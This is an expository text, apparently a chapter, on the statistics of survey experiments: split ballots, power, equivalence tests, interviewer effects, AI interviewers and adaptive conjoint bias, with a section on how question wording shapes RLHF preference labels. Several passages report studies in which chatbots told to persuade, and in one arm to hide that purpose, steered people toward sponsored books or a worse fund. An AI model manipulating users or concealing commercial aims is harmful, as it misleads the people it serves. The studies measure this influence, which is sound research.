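Two arms will nearly always differ a little by chance, so the researcher needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. Let p1 and p0 be the percentages in the two arms, written as fractions, and let n1 and n0 be the numbers of people. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment, is

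SE = √[ p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0 ].

The test statistic is the gap divided by this standard error:

z = (p1 − p0) / SE.

If the wording makes no difference, z will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers conventionally call any result outside that range statistically significant.

Fowler (2004), in *More on the value of split ballots*, describes two versions of a question about drinking. One asked people whether they had ever had at least 12 alcoholic drinks in any one year, and 71% of 77 people said yes. The other asked whether they had ever averaged more than one drink per month in any one year, which is almost the same amount, and 53% of 79 people said yes. The 18-point difference has a standard error of 7.6 points, so z is about 2.4 and the difference is statistically significant. Fowler suspects that some people took the second version to mean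 that they had to have drunk alcohol in every month.

To plan an experiment, the researcher turns the calculation round. The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, and a common target is 80%. The estimated gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. Estimates scatter around the true gap, and for 80% of them to clear that threshold, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. It must therefore be 2.8 standard errors wide. With the same number of people, n, in each arm, this gives

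n = 7.85 × [ p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0) ] / (p1 − p0)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, before rounding.

For Rugg's percentages, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.436 ÷ 0.0441, or about 80 people per arm. Detecting a 5-point gap when both percentages are near 50% requires 7.85 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per arm. Halving the gap quadruples the required sample.

Fowler recommends running split ballots as pretests before a full survey, and most of the examples he gives had about 75 people per version. That is enough to detect an effect as large as Rugg's, but when about half of respondents choose an answer, there is only about a one in four chance of detecting a 10-point gap. A gap has to reach about 16 points to be significant in a sample this small, so a pretest that does detect a true 10-point effect will always overestimate it.

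Small pretests are still better than relying on judgement. Fowler's team asked people on how many of the past 30 days they had done strenuous tasks around the home. The average was 4.7 days when the question listed examples, such as shovelling soil or moving furniture, and 2.7 days when it didn't. In a similar comparison, naming the different kinds of dentist in a question about dental visits made no detectable difference. Fowler doubts that even a skilled question writer could have predicted both results.

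### When the two versions agree

Fowler concludes that the extra wording had "essentially no effect" on the dental question. Of the 77 people asked the version with examples, 60% said they had seen a dentist within six months, compared with 57% of the 79 asked the version without them. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +18 points, so the effect could be almost as large as the one in the drinking experiment. A non-significant result from so few people is very weak evidence that a wording is harmless.

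Schuman and Presser asked whether there should be a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a fuel shortage, and 38.3% said yes. When they added "or do you oppose such a law?", only 29.4% did. Mentioning the opposing side evidently matters, but full sentences for both sides take longer to read out. In *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions*, Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005) tested whether a brief mention was enough. In two national telephone surveys in 2002, they asked whether the US government was doing enough to protect citizens' rights as it conducted the war on terrorism. The short version asked whether it "is or is not" doing enough, and the long version spelled out both positions.

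| Survey | Said "doing enough", short version | Said "doing enough", long version |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | 67.4% of 479 people | 66.5% of 487 people |
| December 2002 | 64.2% of 581 people | 63.6% of 585 people |

Neither difference is close to significant, but to argue that the versions are interchangeable, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The versions are declared equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a difference beyond the margin in each direction. The burden of proof now falls on the claim of equivalence, because a small sample gives a wide interval and so fails the test.

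Shaeffer and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their figures are enough for one. With a margin of 5 points either way, both surveys narrowly fail, since the interval is −4.1 to 5.9 points for June and −4.0 to 5.2 for December. If the effect was the same in both, pooling them gives an interval of about −3 to 4 points, which passes. This is good evidence that the choice between these two versions changes the result by less than 5 points, but it doesn't rule out a 3-point effect. Researchers should choose the margin before seeing the data, because any two questions will pass if the margin is wide enough. An equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs about 1,710 people per arm for 80% power, assuming that the true difference is zero and the percentages are near 50%.

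Even when a split-ballot experiment gives convincing evidence that wording had no effect, the result applies only to the words that differed between versions. Both of the 2002 versions began by mentioning the war on terrorism. If that phrase made people more forgiving of the government, it did so equally in both arms, and the comparison could not reveal it. Likewise, Rugg's experiment can't show what people would have said if he had described the speeches more mildly than "against democracy".

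Testing many questions makes at least one false positive more likely. If a researcher runs 20 independent split-ballot experiments on wordings that have no effect, and tests each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real effects harder to find. The sample needed to detect a 5-point gap rises from 1,570 to about 2,990 per arm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the results the researcher reports. It suits a first screening of a long questionnaire, where a second experiment can check every suspicious item. Bonferroni is safer if a single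 positive result would be enough to condemn a questioner.

In the 2002 surveys, Shaeffer and colleagues also checked whether the short and long versions differed in how closely their answers matched people's answers to related questions. Of nine comparisons, one was significant at the 5% level, for a question on whether President Bush had made the country safer. With nine independent tests, there is a 37% chance of at least one such result even if the versions don't differ. The Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.6%, and this result's p-value, roughly 4%, is well above it.

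### Preference labels for training AI

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of two outputs or behaviours they prefer, and an algorithm uses these choices, called labels, to estimate a reward function that the system is trained to maximise. If the wording of the question changes the labels, it can also change what the system learns to do.

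Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a split ballot to test whether the method of asking people their preferences shapes their answers. Participants first learned the rules of a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Most moves lose a point or two, coins earn a point, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants then compared pairs of paths, most of them three moves long.

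People can sensibly judge such a path by the total points scored along it or by how good the driving decisions were, given where the van could go next. A path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may score more points than another path but reflect worse decisions. Learning algorithms have to assume that people judge in one of these two ways, and the researchers wanted to know whether the question could lead people to judge in the way an algorithm assumes. They were trying to influence people deliberately, but the same experiment would also detect accidental influence.

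Everyone received the same training, and the three arms differed only in the question. The control arm saw "Which path do you prefer?" Each of the other two arms saw a question meant to favour a particular way of judging. All arms used the same set of pairs, and the nine people in each arm labelled up to 50 pairs each. Excluding "can't tell" answers, there were between 434 and 442 labels per arm.

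| Question | Intended way of judging | Labels that fit it in the control arm | Labels that fit it with this question | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points scored | 54.8% | 65.2% | 0.016 |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% | 0.71 |

Asking about immediate outcomes shifted the labels by about 10 points, while asking about decision-making had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that people already tended to judge by decisions when asked the neutral question. The labels could still have improved, though, since a separate group that the researchers explicitly trained to judge this way reached 75.4%.

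The evidence for the 10-point shift is weaker than its p-value suggests. The tests count labels as if each came from a different person, but only nine people produced all the labels in an arm. If two of them had judged all the pairs by points instead of half, that alone would have moved the arm's figure by 11 points.

The researchers also discarded the data of 33 of the 60 participants, some because they had failed a test of the rules and others because they had at some point preferred a path that ended in the worst possible outcome. The second reason is a problem for a randomized experiment because it depends on the labels, which the question might have affected. The exclusions removed 11 of 20 people from the control arm, 9 of 18 from the "immediate outcomes" arm and 13 of 22 from the "decision-making" arm. These proportions are similar, but the people who remained in each arm may no longer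 have been comparable.

Another experiment in the same study, with about 40 people per arm, gives firmer evidence that labels are malleable. The researchers kept the question the same but displayed each path's score beside the path. Nobody told participants to use the score, yet 75.3% of labels fitted the points rule, compared with 48.6% when no score appeared.

In a follow-up on wording, with ten people per arm, the grid contained tunnels that sent the van to a random place, which separated the quality of a decision from its outcome. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would judge by the van's prospects at the end of the path, including any luck along the way. The wording did not significantly shift the labels in that direction, but it did significantly shift them towards judging by the quality of decisions. Testing only for the intended effect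 would have missed this.

Unlike opinion pollsters, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check their results against a known answer. They had taught everyone the scoring rules, so they knew what the learning algorithm ought to recover from the labels. In the original game, when the algorithm assumed the way of judging that matched the question, both reworded questions produced reward functions that led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did. That is a reason to prefer one wording over another for this purpose. Developers can't make the same check when they ask people to compare two chatbot answers, because nobody knows in advance what those people value.

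The researchers proposed question wordings, shortlisted three for each way of judging, and voted by ranking them. One losing candidate was "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", and its effect on answers remains unknown. A split-ballot experiment covers only versions written beforehand. That is manageable for a fixed questionnaire, but an interviewer like the GPT-4 system that Li and colleagues built composes new questions for each person, so there is no complete list of wordings to compare.

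## Random assignment of interviewers and of whole questioning policies

A researcher can test an interviewer's influence by randomly assigning people to interviewers and comparing what the interviewers record. The test doesn't require a list of the questions, so it also suits AI systems that compose their own. Statisticians have used it on human interviewers since at least the early 1960s. Because the comparison covers everything an interviewer does, it can detect selective coverage as well as answer change.

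### Differences between human interviewers

Suppose 20 people interview 1,000 travellers about the coach and the sleeper, and a computer assigns 50 travellers to each interviewer at random. Survey researchers call this an *interpenetrated design*. Each interviewer questions a random sample of the same population, so if the interviewers have no influence, the shares they record for the sleeper will differ only by chance. If half of all travellers want the sleeper, those shares will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from chance alone. A larger spread suggests that the interviewers influenced the answers.

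The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures the extra scatter. The University of Michigan's *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* defines it as

ρ = variance between interviewers ÷ (variance between interviewers + variance within interviewers),

where the variance between interviewers leaves out the part due to chance. A value of 0.02 looks negligible. But for a yes/no question with answers near 50%, it means that the interviewers' own effects have a standard deviation of 7 points. One interviewer might tend to record 57% for the sleeper and another 43%.

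The *design effect* is the factor by which this multiplies the variance of the survey's overall result, compared with a survey that uses a different interviewer for every person. If each interviewer conducts m interviews, it equals

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.02 and 50 interviews per interviewer, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The variance roughly doubles because interviewer effects add about as much scatter as chance does. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, so the 1,000 interviews are only as informative as 505 interviews by 505 different interviewers.

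*Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects* (Schnell and Kreuter, 2005) reports that ρ averages about 0.01 in telephone surveys and seldom exceeds 0.1. Even the average value matters, because telephone interviewers often complete 60 or 70 interviews each. With 70 interviews per interviewer, a ρ of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1.69.

Face-to-face surveys are harder to analyse, because each interviewer normally covers one neighbourhood. If the answers from a neighbourhood are similar, the cause could be the interviewer or similarities between neighbours. In a German survey about fear of crime, Schnell and Kreuter had two survey firms each send an interviewer to the same neighbourhoods, and divided the addresses between the firms at random. They analysed 118 questions that 264 interviewers had put to 2,280 people. On average, interviewers accounted for 77% of the combined variation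 from interviewers and neighbourhoods. A postal survey in the same places, which used no interviewers, showed much less clustering of answers.

The interviewers' share was larger for some kinds of question than for others:

| Property of the question | Interviewers' average share when present | When absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 84% | 69% |
| About an opinion, not a checkable fact | 83% | 71% |
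| No answer options read out | 84% | 75% |
| Difficult to answer | 78% | 75% |

Only the differences for sensitive questions and opinions were statistically significant. Schnell and Kreuter think that people look to the interviewer for help when they have no firm answer. That fits one odd result. Interviewers accounted for 67% of the clustering in reported distances to the nearest railway station, which is a factual matter but one that few people know offhand.

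A positive ρ can arise even when interviewers don't change anyone's answers. Zins and Burgard (2020), in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, point out that interviewers also differ in whom they persuade to take part. Assigning addresses at random doesn't remove this difference, so some of the variation between interviewers may come from who agreed to be interviewed.

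### When one AI conducts every interview

In the model that Zins and Burgard use, the answer that interviewer i records for person k is

y = μ + I + e,

where μ is the person's own value, I is the interviewer's effect and e is all other error. The interviewer effects average zero, and the test works by looking for differences between them. If a single AI model with a single set of instructions interviews everyone, there is only one I. It shifts the whole survey by a constant amount, and nothing in the data separates that shift from what people think.

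Zins and Burgard wrote about human interviewers, so applying their model to AI is an inference. Suppose AI interviewers with different designs would vary as much as human interviewers with ρ = 0.02. If a survey uses just one of them, m equals the whole sample, so 1,000 interviews have a design effect of 20.98 and an effective sample size of 48. A million interviews would raise the effective sample size only to 50. The survey's data can't reveal this problem, because estimating ρ takes at least two interviewers and an ordinary margin of error would treat all the interviews as independent.

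A language model usually phrases things a little differently in each conversation, but this variation only adds noise around the model's average effect, which is what the researcher needs to know.

To make the test work again, a researcher can randomly assign people to several models, prompts or questioning policies, and treat each version as a separate interviewer. The versions could also differ in voice. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* that many speech systems can use a different voice for each call, which might have effects similar to changing the human interviewer, although nobody had yet run the experiment. The chance of detecting an interviewer effect also depends on the number of versions. If ρ is 0.02, the chance is just under 80% when 1,000 people are split among ten versions, and about 56% when they are split between two.

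Even with many versions, the test can't detect an effect that they all share. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, everyone who used a chatbot got one of five language models at random. Instructions to promote the sponsored books raised the share of people choosing one by 34 percentage points, compared with a chatbot that had no instructions to persuade. Among people whose chatbot had those instructions, that share did not differ significantly between any two models, so an analyst who compared only these five groups would have missed the entire effect. With about 80 people per model, even a 20-point difference between two models could have gone undetected.

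Including an arm with different instructions revealed the effect. A researcher testing whether an assistant's questions favour the sleeper train should therefore include a version without the suspected cause, such as a prompt that doesn't mention the commission. Comparing five models with the same commission could miss the bias, because all five might favour the train.

### Separating the chat from the persuasion

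Salvi and colleagues tested whole policies, from the opening message to the final choice. They also added a second outcome by letting each participant keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. They then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after the researchers revealed the sponsorship |
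|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its purpose | 40.7% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

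The persuasive chatbot differed from the search page both in being a chatbot and in having instructions to persuade. The neutral chatbot lets us separate these two effects. Switching from search to chat raised the sponsored share by 4 points, which could be chance, and the instructions added the other 34. The warning and labels made no significant difference. The last two arms belonged to a second study, run two weeks after the first. Random assignment doesn't cover comparisons between the two studies, so those comparisons depend on the participants having been similar.

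The share of people who kept their book did not differ significantly between any two arms. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots generated genuine conviction, because people who had only gone along with a suggestion would have taken the dollar more often. The evidence for this is fairly weak. About two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them can't have valued their choice very highly. The confidence interval for the difference in keep rates between the persuasive chatbot and the search page runs from −4.7 to 13.8 points. The chatbot redirected a net 39 people in every 100, and the keep rate among those people could have fallen by 12 points without taking the overall difference outside that interval.

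Conviction wouldn't rule out influence in any case. Someone who keeps the book may want it only because of the chatbot. The drop of about 5 points after the researchers revealed the sponsorship suggests that a few people thought so themselves, although some of it may be a reaction to learning about any promotion at all. The keep rate also fell by 3 points with the neutral chatbot. (The researchers later paid people the price of their book because they couldn't deliver the books, but they discovered this only after collecting the data.)

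Nobody can say which e-book a participant should have chosen, but Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants two index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. When there is a right answer, an experiment can show whether the influence helped or harmed people as well as how large it was.

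### Asking people to confirm what they meant

An interviewer can also influence the recorded answers without promoting anything. Earlier research reviewed by Schnell and Kreuter found the strongest interviewer effects where interviewers had some freedom, for example in how to phrase follow-up questions or classify answers. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of freedom to "textbots", chat programs built on GPT-3 and fine-tuned on market research surveys. The researchers, who work at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the experiment on 15–17 July 2024. The survey was completed by 1,803 people from an online panel, 601 in each of three arms.

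The survey asked about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, people's main source of news and their occupation. In the control arm, the textbot asked no follow-up questions. In the elaboration arm, it asked for more detail or for a more relevant answer. In the confirmation arm, it sorted each answer into a category, such as inflation, and asked whether that was correct. If the person said no, or the textbot had found no suitable category, it showed a list to choose from.

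Respondents nearly always said yes. Three human coders later classified a sample of 100 answers to each question, without asking the respondents, and were much less likely to agree with the textbot.

| Question | Proposed categories that respondents accepted | Proposed categories that most coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 95.9% | 79.7% |
| Whether the economy is doing well or badly | 96.2% | 90.9% |
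| Reasons for that view | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| Main source of news | 93.0% | 60.9% |
| Occupation | 91.8% | 77.9% |

When respondents gave reasons for their view of the economy, the coders rejected about 33 out of every 100 categories the textbot proposed, but respondents rejected only 4. If the coders were right, respondents accepted at least 29 of the 33 wrong categories. The coders also decided that 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question, fitted none of the categories. Fewer than 5% of respondents said the same about their own answers.

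Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. That is plausible, but respondents know what they meant by their answers, which the coders had to judge from the text alone. Someone who wrote "everything costs too much" might sincerely accept "wages" as a summary. The researchers assigned people to arms at random, but the textbot chose each category to fit the answer, so the acceptance rates don't come from a randomized comparison. In a better test, the textbot would propose a wrong category to a random subset of respondents, and the researchers would count how many accept it.

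The mistakes distorted the results less across the whole sample. The shares of people in each category correlated at 0.75 to 0.88 with those in the other arms. Categories that were common in one arm were also common in the others, although with correlations of that size, some of their shares could still differ by several percentage points.

People in the elaboration arm gave more specific answers and more explanations. Those who finished also took longer, with a median of 4.9 minutes compared with 2.5 in the control arm.

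Newer systems can do more. In one study that Tirumala and colleagues review, an AI interviewer with a synthetic voice conducted a 123-question survey that took about half an hour. If someone answered "liberal" when the options were "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal", it could ask which they meant. A system that interprets answers more accurately will propose fewer wrong categories, but people may be no more likely to reject the wrong ones it still proposes.

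People may even be less likely to object to an assistant's plan once it has asked them questions. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people accepted 60% of an assistant's plans unchanged if it had asked clarifying questions first, and 46% if it hadn't. For plans that broke one of the stated requirements, the figures were 52% and 39%. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty plans when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else.

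These results are relevant to influence only if a system records acceptance as a preference, since the experiment didn't measure whether people wanted anything different. The two arms also differed in how the assistant chose its plans. It used people's replies to tailor them, but without replies it chose between the options at random. Some of the additional acceptance may therefore reflect plans that suited people better.

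### What 41 interviews can rule out

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to a chat interview about how they seek help with their studies, conducted by either an AI system or one of two trained human interviewers. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had. The analysis covered 20 AI interviews and 21 human ones. The AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers.

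Two coders rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance and specificity. The interval for the difference in relevance runs from −0.11 to 0.05, which rules out a difference larger than about a tenth of a point. But nearly all the answers got the top mark, so the scale could only have revealed gross failures. The interval for specificity runs from −0.71 to 0.36, so the human interviewers could have been better by half a point or more. Guven and colleagues say that they failed to detect a difference and did not show that there was none.

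Neither measure concerns what the students wanted or believed, so the trial does not directly test influence. It would have been a very weak test of it. If the students had answered a yes/no question and about half had said yes, the 95% interval for the difference between the arms would have been about ±31 percentage points. An effect the size of the 20-point effect of the travel assistant's questions would usually have gone undetected. Two human interviewers are also too few to show how much human interviewers differ from one another.

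### Finding the turn that made the difference

A difference in answers between two whole policies could come from any turn in the conversation. Salvi and colleagues looked for the cause by classifying the tactics in each chat. The best predictor of someone choosing a sponsored book was the model casting doubt on the other books. Other things being equal, people were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model cast doubt on every rival book and no sponsored one than when it treated both kinds alike.

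As Salvi and colleagues acknowledge, that figure is an association, because the models chose their tactics in response to what people said. A chatbot might voice doubts about a rival book because the participant already seemed unenthusiastic. To measure the tactic's effect, a researcher could forbid it in a randomly chosen half of the conversations.

Another approach is to randomize a single turn. The travel assistant could choose at random whether its third question is about comfort or price, then continue as usual. This is a split-ballot experiment in the middle of a conversation. It measures the effect of that one choice, including any effect on the questions that follow, but only for conversations that reach a third question.

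### People who leave before the end

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start of the interview. If one policy drives more people away, the arms may no longer be comparable by the end. In the NORC experiment, dropout differed by arm:

| Arm | Finished | Dropped out | Dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 601 | 43 | 6.7% |
| Confirmation | 601 | 64 | 9.6% |
| Elaboration | 601 | 88 | 12.8% |

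(Barari and colleagues place the 88 in the confirmation arm at one point in their text, but in the elaboration arm in their table of completions and their other analyses.) The equal numbers of finishers are not reassuring, because the researchers kept recruiting until each arm had 601.

Suppose that 50% of the people who finished each of the control and elaboration arms had chosen the sleeper, so that the apparent effect was zero. If everyone who left the control arm wanted the sleeper and everyone who left the elaboration arm wanted the coach, the true shares preferring the sleeper among all who started would be 53.3% and 43.6%. It is equally possible that the dropouts' preferences were reversed, so the true effect could lie anywhere between about −10 and +10 points.

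This range narrows if we assume that everyone who finished the elaboration interview would also have finished the shorter control interview. Under that assumption, about 6.5% of the people who finished the control interview would have left the elaboration one. The researcher can't identify them, but can calculate the effect if they all wanted the sleeper and if they all wanted the coach. For people who would finish either interview, the effect then lies between about −3.5 and +3.5 points. Recruiting more people doesn't shrink either range.

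Skipped questions and discarded interviews cause the same problem. In the trial by Guven and colleagues, 5 of the 20 students with an AI interviewer skipped at least one question, while none of the 21 with a human interviewer did. The AI also malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews but kept its four human ones. They repeated the analysis without any first-day interviews and reached the same conclusions, although the possible advantage of human interviewers in specificity rose to nearly a full point.

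A researcher can reduce the damage from dropout by asking people for their final choice as they leave, or by contacting them afterwards. Reporting dropout for each arm as a result also helps, because a policy that drives away travellers who care about price will change the overall record even if it never changes anyone's answer.

### Arms with different questions

People in different arms may not have answered the same questions. In the NORC survey, people in the control arm picked a news source from a list, while those in the other two arms typed an answer. A difference between the control arm and the confirmation arm could come from the list or from the request to confirm. Guven and colleagues dropped a planned third topic from their analysis because the human interviewers rarely reached it in the half-hour slots.

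The difficulty is greater when both policies are adaptive. Two versions of the travel assistant might each ask some people whether they would pay £70 more for the sleeper, but choose those people in different ways. Comparing only those people's answers would bring back a selection artefact, even if the researcher assigned the versions at random. The comparison has to include everyone in each arm, so it can use only the final records and any questions that everyone answered.

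Final records are comparable only if they describe the same thing. If one version records a choice between the coach and the sleeper and the other records how much each traveller values comfort, the researcher needs a rule for turning comfort scores into choices, and that rule may itself create a difference between the versions. If both versions record a choice, the researcher can also ask everyone directly at the end whether they want the coach or the sleeper. When the direct answers agree across versions but the records differ, selective coverage is the more likely explanation, because the questions haven't changed what travellers say on average.

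## Differences between adaptive and fixed questioning that are not influence

The way an adaptive policy chooses its questions can also create a gap between the records, even if respondents are randomly assigned to policies, the analysis includes all of them, and they all answer without bias. The best evidence comes from *conjoint analysis*, a market research method for estimating how much people value each feature of a product from their comparisons of whole products.

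In one common form, each question shows two versions of a product, and people mark on a scale which they prefer and by how much. Suppose a traveller compares a sleeper train that has beds but no shower with one that has a shower but no beds. If the *weights* w_bed and w_shower are what the two features are worth to this traveller, the analyst assumes that

answer = w_bed − w_shower + error,

where the error averages zero. After enough comparisons, the analyst can estimate the weights by least squares, which means finding the values that leave the smallest total of squared errors.

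A fixed design lists all the comparisons in advance. The best-known adaptive design is Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a program from Sawtooth Software. ACA first asks people how important each feature is to them, to get a rough set of weights. It then looks for pairs of products that the person should find almost equally attractive, on the reasoning that an easy choice reveals little about what someone wants. It updates the weights after every answer.

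### What a handle is worth

Dahan, Hauser and colleagues (2002), in *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis*, randomly assigned more than 300 people to different online questionnaires about a new laptop bag. The bag had nine optional features and cost between $70 and $100. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, compared the 88 people who got fixed questions with the 80 who got ACA's questions, using 16 comparisons from each person. These are some of the average weights, with the dollar values they imply:

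| Feature | Weight, fixed questions | Weight, adaptive questions | Value, fixed | Value, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price ($70 instead of $100) | 54.0 | 59.6 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Handle | 28.0 | 55.5 | $15.54 | $27.91 |
| Colour | 27.7 | 49.8 | $15.39 | $25.03 |
| Logo | 24.3 | 18.4 | $13.49 | $9.26 |
| Size | 7.3 | 38.2 | $4.04 | $19.20 |

The dollar values come from comparing each weight with the weight for price. With fixed questions, a handle mattered about half as much as saving $30, so it was worth about $15.

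On average, the weights were 42% larger in the adaptive arm. A company that had to charge $20 for a handle would include one if it believed the adaptive results and leave it out if it believed the fixed ones. Although the researchers assigned people at random, the larger weights don't necessarily mean that the adaptive questions made people care more about handles.

### Inflated weights from unbiased answers

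Hauser and Toubia then simulated 1,000 respondents who couldn't be influenced. All had the same true weights for ten features, from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. Each answered 20 comparisons chosen by ACA's rule, and every answer was the true value plus a random error that averaged zero.

All ten estimated weights were too high. The smallest was 11.8 instead of 10, and the largest was 111.6 instead of 100. The estimates were about 18% too high for the two smallest weights and 11% to 13% too high for most of the others.

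If every weight had grown by the same proportion, the dollar values would have stayed the same. But price had one of the smallest weights in this simulation, so its weight grew by a larger proportion than most. The value of the most important feature therefore fell from $150 to $142, and a company that could make it for $145 would have wrongly dropped it.

### How an error chooses the next question

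Hauser and Toubia explain the inflation using a product with only two features. Suppose a bed is worth £30 to every traveller and a shower £20. The first question asks how much more a bed is worth than a shower, and the true answer is £10. Half the travellers answer £20 too high and the other half £20 too low, so the average answer is still £10.

The second question asks for the value of one feature on its own. The adaptive rule picks a comparison that is close to a tie, so it asks about whichever feature seems to be worth less. We assume that everyone answers this question accurately, since errors would average out.

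| Error in first answer | First answer | Second question is about | Estimate for bed | Estimate for shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +£20 | £30 | Shower | £20 + £30 = £50 | £20 |
| −£20 | −£10 | Bed | £30 | £30 + £10 = £40 |
| Average | £10 | | £40 | £30 |
| True value | £10 | | £30 | £20 |

The estimates for both features come out £10 too high, even though the errors cancel in the answers. When the first error makes the bed look better than it is, the rule selects a question about the shower, and the analyst adds the size of the error to the estimate for the bed. When the error makes the bed look worse, the rule selects a question about the bed, and the analyst adds the size of the error to the estimate for the shower.

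A fixed policy that always asked about the shower second would avoid this. It would put the bed at £50 for half the travellers and £10 for the other half, which averages £30.

*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* proves the general result for two features. If errors average zero and are sometimes large enough to reverse the apparent order of the features, both weights come out too high by the same amount. That amount is a larger proportion of the smaller weight. In the rail example, it is 33% of the bed's weight and 50% of the shower's.

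With more features, the cause is a form of the *winner's curse* from auction theory. When several companies bid for an oil field without knowing its value, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. Similarly, when ACA searches a long list of possible comparisons for the one closest to a tie, it tends to find one whose imbalance it has underestimated. The answer then turns out stronger than ACA predicted, and the update tends to raise the weights overall.

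### Four tests of the explanation

Hauser and Toubia checked this explanation with further simulations, most with true weights that averaged 50. ACA's rule made the estimated weights 4.21 points too high on average. When they changed the rule to ignore how balanced the comparisons were, the bias fell to 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

The bias also disappeared when they allowed only comparisons with equal numbers of features on each side. In such comparisons, an unexpectedly strong answer raises the weights on one side and lowers those on the other by about the same total.

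The third test varied the length of the interview. The bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off. As Hauser and Toubia warn, an analyst who followed the estimates from question to question could wrongly think that people's preferences were changing.

In the last and most direct test, Hauser and Toubia kept the list of questions each simulated person had received but drew new random errors for the answers. The comparisons were as balanced as before, but the errors no longer affected which questions came next, and the bias disappeared. In the rail example, the travellers who got the shower question would now be as likely to have understated the bed's advantage in their first answer as to have overstated it.

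An adaptive policy doesn't have to cause this problem. Hauser and Toubia cite earlier simulations in which ACA's rule inflated the weights by 6.6% on average. A different adaptive rule, which selects questions to best narrow down the possible weights, produced a bias of 1% at most.

### When people want different things

The travellers in the rail example all wanted the same things. Suppose instead that half of them value a bed at £40 and a shower at £20, the other half value them the other way round, and nobody makes errors. Under the adaptive rule, the second question is about the feature each traveller values less, so every reply to it is £20.

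An analyst who works out each traveller's weights separately will get all of them right. But because nobody was asked directly about the feature they valued more, an analyst who fits a single pair of weights to everybody's answers will get £20 for each feature, although the true averages are £30.

In a simulation where people's tastes varied, Hauser and Toubia found that pooling the answers in this way made ACA's weights 41% too low. Giving the same questions to simulated people with newly drawn tastes removed this bias, but drawing new errors did not.

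In the laptop bag data, the gap between the adaptive and fixed arms depended heavily on the analysis. The weights were 42% higher in the adaptive arm when Hauser and Toubia estimated each person's weights separately and averaged them, but 53% lower when they pooled the answers. Both analyses used the same people and the same answers, so at least one of these gaps must be a very poor measure of influence.

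### Can the analyst ignore how the questions were chosen?

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that once researchers have collected the data, they can ignore how an adaptive policy chose the questions. Their argument concerns the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed data for each possible set of weights, w. For a whole interview, it is the product over all the questions, t, of

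P(answer t | question t, w) × P(question t | earlier questions and answers).

The second term doesn't contain the weights w, because the program chooses each question using only the earlier record. The term therefore can't affect which weights fit the data best, so the analyst can treat the questions as if they were fixed in advance.

Liu, Otter and Allenby accept that the bias exists. In a companion paper, *Endogeneity Bias – Fact or Fiction?* (Sawtooth Software conference proceedings, 2008), they simulated people who answered three questions, the third of which depended on the first two answers. The true weights were 1 and 2, and the estimates averaged 1.198 and 2.406, about 20% too high. But they argue that bias describes an average over many imaginary data sets, while a researcher has to draw conclusions from the one that exists.

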